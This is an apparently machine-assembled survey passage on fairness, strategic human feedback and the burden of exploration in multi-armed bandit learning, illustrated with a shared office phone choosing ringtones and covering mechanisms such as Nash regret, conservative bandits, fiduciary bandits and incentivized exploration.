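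Some sets of guarantees are impossible to meet, such as 60% for everyone in the office. Manupriya and colleagues show that a solution always exists if the fractions add up to at most 1, or if none exceeds the larger of 1/N and 1/K. Ignoring logarithms, their UCB method has regret of order √T for the sum and T^(3/4) for the total shortfall below the guarantees. Keeping the two separate is useful because a learner that misses the guarantees can earn a higher sum than the best fair policy, and a combined score could hide this. Someone still has to choose the fractions, but "at least 30% of what you could have had" is easier for a colleague to check than an exponent.

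### Learning several value systems

A designer can also avoid combining everyone's preferences into one score. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides people into groups with similar priorities and learns a separate policy for each group. People compare pairs of behaviours, saying which one they prefer overall and which one better serves each value on a list. The algorithm uses the answers about values to learn a shared measure of each value, and the overall preferences to learn how much weight each group gives to each value.

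Two measures help determine how many groups to use. Representativeness is the average share of comparisons on which people agree with the priorities of their assigned group. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. For the choice between vibrating and the soft ring, a single group that followed the majority would have a representativeness of 0.6, and two groups would have the maximum of 1.

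The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how important it is to them. Two colleagues who both care about "consideration" might break this assumption if one takes it to mean silence and the other takes it to mean never missing a call. Representativeness is also an average over people, so it has the same weakness as the sum. If one colleague in a hundred has unusual priorities, assigning that person to the wrong group can lower representativeness by at most 0.01.

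Separate policies work well when each group can have its own outcome, as with film recommendations. In the office, the algorithm would learn that four people want one signal and six want another, but the phone can make only one sound per call.

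## People who change their behaviour to steer the agent

The methods described so far assume that people's ratings and choices reflect their preferences. But people who know that an agent is learning from them may change their behaviour to influence what it does next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 750 people and a custom music player. Participants who heard that the algorithm paid attention mainly to "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it paid attention mainly to listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behaviour on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

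These listeners could influence only their own recommendations. In a shared office, a colleague who steers the phone also changes what everyone else hears.

### Letting people choose the arms

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people without knowing their preferences. Unlike in an assistance game with one person, goals can conflict, because the robot tries to maximize the average reward while each person tries to maximize their own.

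Their bandit version is called the multi-principal bandit apprentice. Each person has a fixed reward for every arm, and these rewards add up to 1. People know their own rewards from the start. In each round, the robot either picks an arm itself or lets one person pick. Everyone receives their own reward from the chosen arm, but the robot sees only which arm was picked. Regret is defined in terms of the group's average reward.

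The robot explores by giving people control. They already know what they like, so they are not experimenting, but each choice they make affects everyone else.

### Why honesty is not enough

Suppose three people have these rewards:

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Second person | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Third person | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

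If everyone honestly picks their favourite, the robot sees two people choosing A and one choosing C. An explore-first robot that follows the majority settles on A, although B is better by 0.15 per round on average. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses about 1,500 compared with choosing B. A longer test would not help because nobody ever picks B.

Interpreting the choices more cleverly would not help either, because different preferences can produce the same choices. If the first two people valued only A and the third valued only C, they would make the same choices, but B would be worthless to everyone. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when several people always pick their favourites, an explore-first robot has linear regret for some set of preferences. This problem does not arise with one person, whose favourite is also the best arm.

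Occasional mistakes would make the choices more informative. Fickinger and colleagues model imperfect choices by assuming that a person picks each arm with probability proportional to e^(λ × reward). With λ = 10, the first person would pick A 55% of the time, B 45% and C 0.3%. A robot that knew λ could infer that B was a close second. The theorem concerns the limit as λ goes to infinity, where people stop making mistakes.

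### When misreporting pays

Now suppose the second person values B at 1 and the other arms at 0. Each arm is then one person's favourite, so a robot that counts favourites has a three-way tie. If it breaks the tie at random, the third person gets an average of 1/3 per round. The third person can get 0.49 instead by mostly choosing B during exploration, which makes B win.

This lie doubles the group's average reward from 0.33 to 0.66. But if the first person valued only A, and the second valued B at 0.34 and the other arms at 0.33, the same lie would lower the average from 0.33 to 0.28. The robot sees the same choices in both cases.

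Changing the counting rule cannot remove the problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a deterministic rule has three or more possible outcomes, and everyone always has a best strategy whatever the others do, one person dictates the result. In 1978 he extended this to rules that use chance. Technical conditions aside, if everyone still always has such a strategy, the rule must be a random mixture of rules limited to two outcomes and rules in which one person chooses from a fixed set of lotteries. Fickinger and colleagues show that these limits apply to learning from demonstrations when people care much less about the demonstrations than about what the robot does afterwards.

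One rule that Gibbard's theorem allows is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and uses their favourite arm. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only when it decides the outcome. In the table above, this rule averages 0.28, less than the 0.34 from following the majority.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, for systems that repeatedly choose between two options. For each choice, the system counts how many people prefer each option but ignores how strongly they prefer it, so exaggerating achieves nothing. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that people report their weights directly, so it doesn't address how to learn preferences from noisy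 choices.

### What a lie costs during exploration

In the bandit apprentice, people experience the arms they choose. Someone who picks B to mislead the robot gets B for that round instead of the arm they prefer, so honesty can be worthwhile.

Suppose a person has n turns to choose. Their favourite arm gives them v, and every other arm gives them at least Δ less. If they pick their favourite on less than a share q of their turns, they lose more than (1 − q)nΔ during exploration. The robot then makes a single choice. The lie can gain them at most v, by replacing a worthless arm with their favourite. So if

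n > v / ((1 − q)Δ),

the lie costs more than it can gain, and always choosing the favourite is better. This is the bound that Fickinger and colleagues prove. The argument also needs the other people not to change their own choices in response.

For the third person, v is 0.51 and Δ is 0.02, so with q = 0.9 the bound is 0.51/(0.1 × 0.02) = 255. With more than 255 turns, any strategy that picks C less than 90% of the time is worse than complete honesty.

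A robot that uses only each person's most frequent choice needs less exploration. To mislead it, a person must pick something other than their favourite on at least half their turns, so the same calculation with q = 0.5 gives a threshold of 51.

Both thresholds assume that the robot makes only one choice after exploring. If it makes L choices, a person can gain up to L times as much by lying, and both thresholds grow by a factor of L. With three people, the robot would need 765 rounds of exploration under the first bound for every round in which it used what it had learned.

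### Why decreasing exploration makes lying cheaper

The 375/t schedule from the shared office shows how large the temptation can be. Suppose the phone lets a random colleague choose on each exploratory call, and on the remaining calls uses the signal that the largest number of colleagues usually choose. The three colleagues have the preferences that produced the tie. The third colleague picks B on just over half of their turns, so B becomes their most frequent choice.

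| Calls so far | Third colleague's turns | Cost of the lie | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 247 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 535 | 5.4 | 1,315 |
| 100,000 | 823 | 8.2 | 15,280 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,111 | 11.1 | 156,144 |

The downside of lying grows like log T, while the gain grows almost in proportion to T. An explore-first phone would be even easier to manipulate, because the colleague could stop lying once the phone had committed to an option.

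A constant rate of exploration does not solve the problem unless it is very high. The phone would have to let colleagues choose on at least 47 of every 48 calls to remove the benefit of this lie. The threshold is lower for people with stronger preferences. Someone who valued C at 0.6 and B at 0.4 would have no reason to lie if colleagues chose on two thirds of calls, and someone who valued them at 0.7 and 0.3 would never gain from lying.

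These requirements conflict with consistency because they keep the share of exploratory rounds above a fixed level. A phone that lets random colleagues choose on nearly every call is close to a random dictatorship, which gives people no reason to misreport their preferences but can have linear regret.

### Getting people to reveal more than a favourite

Even when people name their favourites honestly, the robot still doesn't learn that B is a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also look for a mechanism that makes people reveal their whole ranking. They measure it by its distortion, the highest ratio, over all sets of preferences, of the best arm's total reward to the expected total reward of the arm the robot chooses. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the robot's choice gives half the best arm's total reward in expectation.

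Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a later paper with a different subtitle, set out the algorithm in full. With M arms, it makes up to M passes through the group:

1. In pass t, each person names an arm. If they have not named it before, the robot uses it and adds 1/t points to its score.
2. After each pass, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and commits to an arm chosen completely at random.
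3. If it completes all M passes, it commits to an arm with probability proportional to its score.

The robot completes all the passes half the time. Naming the same arm twice earns nothing, so people have a reason to work down their rankings. The researchers assume that people prefer to receive rewards sooner and therefore name the arms they like best first.

The distortion is at most of order √(M log M), whereas a robot that chose an arm at random could have a distortion of M. With 100 arms, these are about 21 and 100, ignoring the constant factor in the first. Even with the lower distortion, the robot could still earn only a small fraction of the best possible reward. In the three-person example at the start, the mechanism earns an expected average of 0.33, slightly less than arm A, because it often chooses at random.

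The algorithm as printed also lets someone who values only one arm raise that arm's share of the total points by naming it repeatedly, which withholds points from the other arms. The robot could close this loophole by requiring everyone to name every arm.

### Collegial mechanisms

The later paper also generalizes the argument about the cost of lying. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Let β be how much a person cares about the direct result of their own demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards. A lie costs at least βΔ and gains at most r, the highest possible reward. If β is greater than r/Δ, honesty is therefore the best strategy under any rule the robot uses. In the first example, β would have to be above 0.51/0.02 = 25.5. (The paper states this bound for tasks with many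 steps as well. There the gain can add up over all the steps while the lie costs as little as Δ, so β would need to be larger.)

A smaller β still helps. For three people and three arms, with a majority vote and random tie-breaking, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one third of possible preferences could give someone a reason to lie when demonstrations have no direct consequences, and one ninth when β = 1. The same geometric argument gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) in general, or about 1.6% for β = 10. The share never reaches zero, because some people are almost indifferent between their top two arms.

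They also simulated two people showing a robot how to move around a small grid. The robot inferred a single set of preferences from the pooled demonstrations. One person was always honest, while the other used an algorithm that quickly found the most advantageous demonstration. The strategic person exaggerated their likes and dislikes, and became honest only when β was above about 100. The group's total reward then rose significantly.

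Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That seems plausible for pranks, but the deterrent is weaker for an office phone, because a colleague who barely prefers one signal to another loses very little by choosing the one they like less.

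### How patience affects the incentive to lie

The calculations so far assume that people value a distant call as much as the next one. If they discount each successive round by a factor δ below 1, the entire future is worth at most 1/(1 − δ) rounds. With δ = 0.99, this effective horizon is 100 rounds, however long the agent runs.

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a seller who repeatedly offers a good to the same buyer, who knows the seller's algorithm in advance. By rejecting high prices at first, the buyer can get an ordinary bandit algorithm to charge very little. The algorithm's ordinary regret is still small, because low prices are the best response to this behaviour. The lower the regret an algorithm guarantees, the faster the buyer can mislead it into lowering its prices.

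Amin and colleagues therefore measure "strategic regret", which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer. They prove that strategic regret is at least proportional to the buyer's effective horizon, written H here. If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, strategic regret grows linearly with the number of rounds under any algorithm.

One of their algorithms works in phases that double in length. In a phase of ℓ rounds, it offers each price about ℓ^α times, then offers only the one that earned the most. Its strategic regret is of order T^α + H^(1/α), ignoring logarithms, so a larger α means more exploration but less damage from patient buyers. Over a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, α = 0.5 gives a regret of about 1,100 if H is 10 and 11,000 if H is 100. Raising α to 0.6 reduces the regret for H = 100 to about 6,100.

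An agent can also discourage lies by reacting slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a person knows the learning algorithm and discounts the future. If the agent waits H ln(H/η) rounds before using any response, the person cannot gain more than η by misleading it. For H = 100 and η = 0.02, the delay is 852 rounds. A colleague whose favourite was better by more than 0.02 would then have no reason to choose anything else.

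The simplest way to add this delay is to run a separate copy of the learner for each round of the delay, which can multiply regret by the length of the delay. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this increase in several settings by collecting feedback in batches. For pricing, they achieve regret of order √T + H, ignoring logarithms. *Learning to Lead* (2025) also uses delay to make a strategic person behave almost as if only the present mattered, and achieves regret of order √T. Delay works less well if people stay in the same office for years and care about that whole period.

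### Strategic feedback in training

Annotators who are paid to compare responses lose nothing by choosing one they dislike. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who label a fixed set of comparisons once and care about the final policy. Suppose one person values only a system's speed and another values only its politeness. Option a scores 0.5 on both, while option b scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on politeness. If both people report honestly, a has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the first person claims to dislike politeness as much as the second likes it, the apparent totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b. The learner then picks b, which raises the first person's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the real total from 1 to 0.75.

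Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a method that makes honesty the best strategy for all k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. This worst case needs many options, since with three options and no negative rewards, choosing at random would achieve at least a third of the best possible welfare.

Their own method leaves people a small incentive to lie. It estimates each person's weight for every feature, takes the median across people and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Exaggerating a weight that is already above the median does not change the median. With d features and n comparisons per person, the gain from lying shrinks like √(d/n) if the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss of welfare shrinks as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, so the welfare guarantee is weak for a small office. The method also assumes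 that the system can adjust each feature independently, which excludes trade-offs such as a signal that can be made easier to notice only by making it louder.

### When the agent can check the answer

Stronger guarantees are possible when feedback concerns a fact. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who report how likely it is that, for example, a road is congested. Each worker wants to maximise their total influence, counting every round equally. The platform later learns the truth and reduces each worker's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report.

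This rewards honesty because a person minimizes their expected squared error by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say so, and 0.40 if they claim to be certain. The platform's regret compared with the most accurate worker is of order √T, even if it hears from only one worker per round. Taking the median report gives linear regret even when everyone is honest, because the platform never learns to rely on the most accurate worker.

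*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) assumes that experts care only about being selected in the next round, but in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) they may care about any future round. Honesty is still their best strategy, even if they know which rounds the agent uses for exploration, as long as they believe outcomes in different rounds are independent. When the agent hears only from the selected expert, regret over T rounds with N experts is of order T^(2/3)·N^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The agent keeps exploration separate from exploitation, and the researchers believe no method that keeps experts honest can achieve a lower power of T.

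If most people are hostile, an agent may not be able to tell from their feedback alone when to trust them. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that the agent then needs outside checks. One term in the paper's regret bound is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the rate of these checks, so checking a quarter as often doubles that term. A navigation service can get such checks from road sensors, but an office phone has no independent record of which signal a colleague prefers.

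## Who bears the cost of exploration

Even when everyone gives honest feedback, the agent's learning burdens some people more than others. In the shared office, the same colleague hears every call, so the person who puts up with the experiments also benefits from them. If the phone moves to a reception desk, a different visitor hears each call. Every learner has the same regret as before if visitors like the three signals as much as the colleague does, but most of the people who hear the experiments leave before the phone has learned anything.

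### Early visitors and later ones

A random choice loses one sixth of an approval on average, so visitor t loses an average of εₜ/6 to exploration. The table compares three methods over 10,000 visitors and excludes exploitation errors. The explore-first phone tries each signal 468 times, in random order.

| Method | Loss for visitor 100 | Loss for visitor 1,000 | Loss for visitor 10,000 | Share borne by the first 1,000 | Total loss |
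|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε = 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 10% | 167 |
| min{1, 375/t} | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 46% | 268 |
| Explore-first | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 71% | 234 |

Under the 375/t schedule, visitor 100 loses about 27 times as much as visitor 10,000. Explore-first is even more uneven, because only the first 1,404 visitors lose anything to exploration. The constant schedule spreads its random choices evenly, but it makes most of its exploitation errors early, when its averages are inaccurate.

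### Nash regret

One remedy is to score the learner in a way that penalizes very unequal treatment. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, replace the average reward over rounds with the geometric mean. If m(t) is the true mean of the arm picked in round t, then

Nash regret = μ₁ − (E[m(1)] × E[m(2)] × … × E[m(T)])^(1/T).

Nash regret applies the Nash welfare of the earlier section to people served one after another instead of all at once. It uses the geometric mean of their expected rewards, which is never larger than the ordinary average, so Nash regret is at least as large as average regret per round. Barman and colleagues give an algorithm whose Nash regret is of order √(K log T/T) when the number of rounds T is known in advance, which is close to the best possible rate. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025)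 shows that random exploration followed by ordinary UCB achieves a similar rate.

The definition takes the expected value for each round before it multiplies. A visitor who hears the full ring therefore counts as reasonably well treated if the phone was equally likely to vibrate. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a clinical trial happens only once, so there are no parallel runs in which the unlucky patients do better. Ghosh takes the geometric mean over each complete run and only then averages across runs:

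μ₁ − E[(m(1) × m(2) × … × m(T))^(1/T)].

A stricter version must hold with high probability in the actual run, rather than only in expectation. The next table gives the three scores for the reception phone, again without exploitation errors.

| Method | Average regret | Nash regret | Nash regret per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε = 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| min{1, 375/t} | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
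| Explore-first | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

If the explore-first phone tried its signals in a fixed order instead of a random one, its Nash regret would rise from 0.026 to 0.029, although visitors would hear each signal equally often. The per-run score would stay at 0.029.

Ghosh's algorithm, Round Robin Nash Confidence Bound, has two phases:

1. Try the arms in rotation until the total reward from one of them exceeds 3,780 ln T.
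2. From then on, score each arm as its average plus 6√(2 × average × ln T / n), where n is its number of trials, and pick the highest.

The bonus shrinks when an arm's average is low, which keeps the learner from returning too often to arms that people hate. Regret per run is again of order √(K log T/T), so the stricter score doesn't worsen the rate. But the first phase is so long that the phone at the reception desk would rotate through the signals the entire time unless the horizon was longer than about 200,000 calls. Ghosh's simulations show regret falling towards zero within 10,000 rounds. The printed threshold there is about 34,800, which no arm could reach, so the simulations presumably used a smaller one.

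The per-run score also fails if some arm has a mean of zero, because trying that arm once makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else did. Ghosh therefore has to assume that every mean is above some positive number.

Neither version addresses the advantage of arriving late. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so 936 rings have the same effect on Nash regret whether the first visitors hear them all or the phone spreads them over the whole period. Nash regret limits how badly the learner treats people, but it does not depend on which people are treated badly.

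### When one group explores for another

Particular groups can also bear a disproportionate share of exploration. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that this may happen to some subgroups of patients. Baek and Farias (2021) prove in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that minimizing total regret can cause this imbalance.

Their simplest example has two groups with one arm in common. Suppose one learner controls the phones at two desks. The phone at desk A can ring softly or fully, and the phone at desk B can vibrate or ring fully. The learner already knows that visitors approve of the soft ring 50% of the time and of vibrating 70% of the time, so it only has to test the full ring. The full ring's true approval rate is 40%, so each trial lowers expected approval by 10 percentage points at desk A and 30 at desk B. By the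 Lai–Robbins formula, the learner would need about 49.7 ln T trials to rule out the full ring using desk A alone, and about 5.2 ln T using desk B alone.

Total lost approvals are lowest when every trial runs at desk A. Desk A's visitors then lose 4.97 ln T approvals, exactly as many as if desk B did not exist. Desk B's visitors lose none, instead of the 1.56 ln T they would lose alone. Baek and Farias prove that under broad conditions, every learner with the lowest possible total regret, including a standard version of UCB, likewise leaves some group with no benefit from sharing data.

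Baek and Farias's remedy is to maximize the product of the groups' savings, where a group's saving is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone. In the example, desk B then runs 2.6 ln T of the trials. Desk A's loss falls to 4.71 ln T and desk B's rises to 0.78 ln T, so both still lose less than they would alone, and total regret is about 10% higher than the minimum. Baek and Farias also tested the method on dosing data for warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. The method balanced the savings across race and age groups with a small increase in total regret.

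### Staying close to a safe default

Conservative bandits limit how much reward exploration can lose at any time. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue along the way. The company has a default arm with mean reward μ₀. At every round t, the sum of the mean rewards of the arms picked so far must be at least (1 − α)·μ₀·t, where α is the fraction the company is prepared to lose.

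Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes these steps in each round:

1. Find the arm that UCB would pick.
2. Calculate a pessimistic estimate of the running total if the learner picks that arm, using the lowest plausible mean for every arm except the default.
3. If this estimate satisfies the constraint, pick the arm. Otherwise, pick the default.

Suppose the default at the reception desk is the soft ring and α is 0.1. The phone must average at least 0.45 approvals per call, so each soft ring adds 0.05 to its reserve. An untested signal might get no approval, which would use up 0.45 of the reserve. The phone therefore rings softly nine times before its first experiment. It can explore more freely once it has enough evidence that vibrating is better than the default.

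The simplest alternative is to use only the default until the reserve is large enough to run UCB without restrictions, but this can multiply regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here. Conservative UCB only adds a term proportional to 1/(αμ₀) to the regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner receives instead of their means.

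A constraint on the running total protects the company better than it protects each visitor. If nine people hear the soft ring, their calls can leave enough slack in the total for the tenth to hear a signal that works badly. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, requiring the expected reward in every round to be at least (1 − α) times the default's. This protects each person, but it requires a way to tell that a new option is safe before anyone has tried it. In a linear bandit, the learner can infer this from similar options. With three unrelated signals, it could never leave the default because results from one signal give no information about the others.

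### Fiduciary bandits

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) proposes a guarantee that applies to each person separately. Each person has a default arm, the one they would choose without the system. Given all the information the system has, following its recommendation must be at least as good in expectation as choosing that default.

Exploration remains possible because the system can recommend a lottery between arms. In the paper's example, three arms have whole-number rewards that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10. Their expected rewards are 15, 10 and 5, so everyone's default is the first arm. The rewards never change, so a single trial reveals an arm's value for good. The first person gets the default. What happens next depends on its value:

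- If it is 5 or less, both other arms look at least as good, and the system can try either.
- If it is above 10, both look worse, and the system can never try them.
- If it is 8, the third arm looks worse but the second looks better. The system can offer a lottery with a 60% chance of the second arm and a 40% chance of the third, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

Finding a better arm makes further exploration easier. If the second arm turns out to be worth 9, the system can send each new person to the third arm with probability 1/4 and to the second otherwise, since this lottery is also worth 8. It repeats the lottery until someone tries the third arm. Bahar and colleagues' algorithm calculates the best order of lotteries in advance, and with enough people it does as well as any system that keeps the guarantee.

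The drawback is that some good arms remain untested. In the example, exploration stops after one person whenever the default is worth more than 10, which happens about 65% of the time. If the default is worth 11, the second arm has a 43% chance of being better but is never tried. In the worst case, with H arms and rewards between 0 and H, the guarantee can reduce the average reward by a factor of about 0.63H. For some less extreme distributions, the best unrestricted system earns at most 8/7 as much as the best system with the guarantee.

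The guarantee is weaker than the word "fiduciary" suggests. A person who draws the third arm from the first lottery gets an option with an expected value of 5, although the default's known value is 8. Bahar and colleagues also define a stricter version that forbids this by applying the test to each arm instead of the lottery, but it can reduce the average reward much further. Even the stricter version compares the recommendation only with the person's default, so the system may still send people to an untested arm with an expected value of 8 after it has found an arm worth 9. An adviser who always used everything they knew to benefit the current client would be a greedy learner and would rarely discover anything.

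### Envy between people who keep coming back

When the same people return, the agent can compensate those who explored earlier. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies a system that serves the same group in every round, one person after another. An arm's reward stays the same within a round and changes between rounds, like a restaurant's daily special. People who arrive later in a round therefore benefit from what earlier people discovered.

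Envy is the largest difference between two people's total rewards so far. In one example, two people are each given one of two arms, whose rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first person gets arm 1. The second also gets arm 1 if its reward was at least 0.5, and otherwise gets arm 2. On average, the first person receives 1/2 and the second receives 5/8.

If the same person always arrives first, envy grows by about 1/8 per round and reaches about 125 after 1,000 rounds. If the order is random, the advantage alternates by chance, and the typical difference after 1,000 rounds is only about 9, though it still grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If the system can encourage whoever is furthest ahead to arrive earlier, even with limited success, expected envy stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are, and the system does not have to change how it picks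 arms.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also describe an algorithm for evenly distributed rewards that never lets envy exceed a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, it keeps almost half of the extra reward that exploration makes possible. These methods don't help a visitor who hears the phone only once.

### People who can refuse

When people decide for themselves whether to explore, instead of the agent deciding for them, they usually explore too little. Slivkins explains that each person would rather benefit from exploration done by others. Someone who tries an unfamiliar restaurant risks a bad meal, while most of the information goes to people who read the review. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, someone who can see the results of others running a standard bandit method can keep their own regret below a constant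 no matter how long the horizon is, while the others' regret keeps growing.

If every visitor to the reception desk saw all earlier reactions and chose the signal, the visitors together would behave like the greedy learner and could stop choosing vibration after one unlucky call. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, by Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), studies whether it helps if each person makes several choices before leaving. A visitor who stays for three calls has some reason to experiment on the first, because the result could improve the other two.

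They prove that this is not enough, because with two arms and any fixed number of choices per person, there is a positive chance that people abandon the better arm for good, so expected regret grows linearly. The result holds whether people care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one. It assumes that each choice takes a little effort and that people can skip a round.

A short visit can overturn only a limited amount of bad evidence. Suppose visitors start with a uniform prior for vibrating, and the first three vibrations all fail. Its expected approval rate is then 1/5, and even two successes in a row would raise it only to 3/7, or 43%. If the soft ring has an expected approval rate of 50%, a visitor with three calls has no reason to start testing vibrating, and neither does the next visitor, who sees the same record. Longer visits may make this kind of failure rarer,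 but Banihashem and colleagues leave open by how much.

Users who can switch to a competitor can avoid being experimented on, but when competition is strong, their freedom to leave can also keep the service from ever improving. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that learn only from the users who choose them. If every user picks the firm with the higher expected reward, each firm does best by being greedy, because exploring makes its service worse in the short term and drives away the users it needs to learn from. In simulations, a firm that explored could enter a "death spiral", in which losing users slowed its learning, which drove away more users. If some users instead choose a firm at random, a sufficiently better learning algorithm wins the other users after an initial phase.

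### Making exploration acceptable

A platform can get self-interested people to explore by controlling what they see. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) divides early users into groups and shows each person only the ratings from their own group. Different groups come to favor different options by chance. The platform then shows the pooled data to everyone who comes later.

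For example, suppose each group at the reception desk tries every signal once, and each later member picks the signal with the best average in the group. The group will keep using the full ring if the first reaction to it is good and the first reactions to the soft ring and vibrating are bad, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%. The same calculation gives 9% for the soft ring and 21% for vibrating. With 50 groups, there is a 95% chance that at least one keeps using the full ring, so the pooled data will probably include many trials of even the worst signal. A version with several levels, in which some people see the combined data of a few groups, matches the best possible regret rates when the number of options is fixed.

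Another method is to give people recommendations without showing them the data behind them. Someone who receives an unusual recommendation cannot tell whether it is an experiment or the best option found so far. If experiments are rare enough, following the recommendation is in the person's own interest. Bahar and colleagues use this idea in a version of their fiduciary system where people can refuse recommendations. The system divides people into blocks and randomly selects one person in each block to explore. If rewards go up to 30, and each arm has at least a 5% chance of looking better than every other arm by more than 1 point, a block contains 601 people.

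Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* that, when each choice combines several arms, people are willing to follow Thompson sampling's recommendations once the platform has enough initial samples of each arm, which somebody still has to provide.

Information can also sustain cooperation among people who stay for the whole period. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, consider m people who face the same bandit problem and each pick an arm in every round. Their mechanism works as follows:

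1. Each person compares the expected reward from continuing to cooperate with the expected reward from learning alone, and leaves for good if cooperating is no better.
2. Those who remain use the arms assigned to them and show one another which arms they used.
3. They share their rewards only with people who followed the assignment.
4. They pass on everything they receive, so that all of them have the same information.

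Revealing the arms before the rewards prevents anyone from skipping their share of exploration and still getting the results. Nobody gains by deviating from the mechanism if everyone else follows it. When the mechanism uses UCB and assigns all m people the same arm, the part of each person's regret that grows with log T is about 1/m of what it would be if that person explored alone.

Barnea and colleagues also show why an unequal burden can destroy cooperation. Suppose each person would have regret R if they learned alone. A plan for ten people randomly selects one to have regret 2R, which leaves the other nine with 0.22R each. Before the draw, everyone expects regret of 0.4R, so they would all join. But the selected person does better by leaving, and so does each person selected next, until all ten are learning alone.

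The mechanism assumes that people can verify which arms others chose and what rewards they received. This is plausible for hospitals sharing test results or programs exchanging signed records, but nobody can verify whether a colleague liked a ringtone. The mechanism also assumes that each arm is equally good for everyone, which excludes the disagreements that make other people's preferences hard to learn.

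### Consent and disclosure

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) argue that it is unethical to experiment on people for the benefit of others. A doctor, for example, should not recommend a treatment she considers inferior, even if what she learned from it would improve care for everyone else. Clients don't want a financial adviser who occasionally recommends doubtful stocks to improve a predictive model, and this is illegal where advisers have a fiduciary duty to their clients. Users could reasonably see such recommendations as a betrayal of trust. Bahar and colleagues add that the problem grows with the importance of the recommendation, so the argument is weaker for a ringtone than for a drug.

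Their argument depends on what the adviser knows at the time, which changes how the decreasing schedules look. The first visitor at the reception desk loses a sixth of an approval in hindsight, but there was no evidence then that any signal was better than another. By call 10,000, the evidence that vibrating is best is overwhelming, yet the phone still uses the full ring on about 1.25% of calls under the 375/t schedule. Early visitors lose more on average, but the late experiments are harder to justify to the people who hear them. A constant ε is worse in this respect because the phone keeps using signals known to be inferior at the same rate forever. UCB and Thompson sampling do better because they mostly try arms that might still be the best.

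People can also go along with an experiment without giving informed consent. Under selective disclosure, the group that keeps choosing the full ring does so freely, but only because the platform hides what the other groups have found. The platform could tell everyone in advance that it withholds some data and why. Models of incentivized exploration already assume that people understand how the system works, so describing its rule does not undermine the method, though showing everyone the results would. Whether this is enough should depend on the stakes. A diner might accept an occasional experimental recommendation in return for better ones later, but a patient would want to know that the doctor had seen evidence against the treatment.

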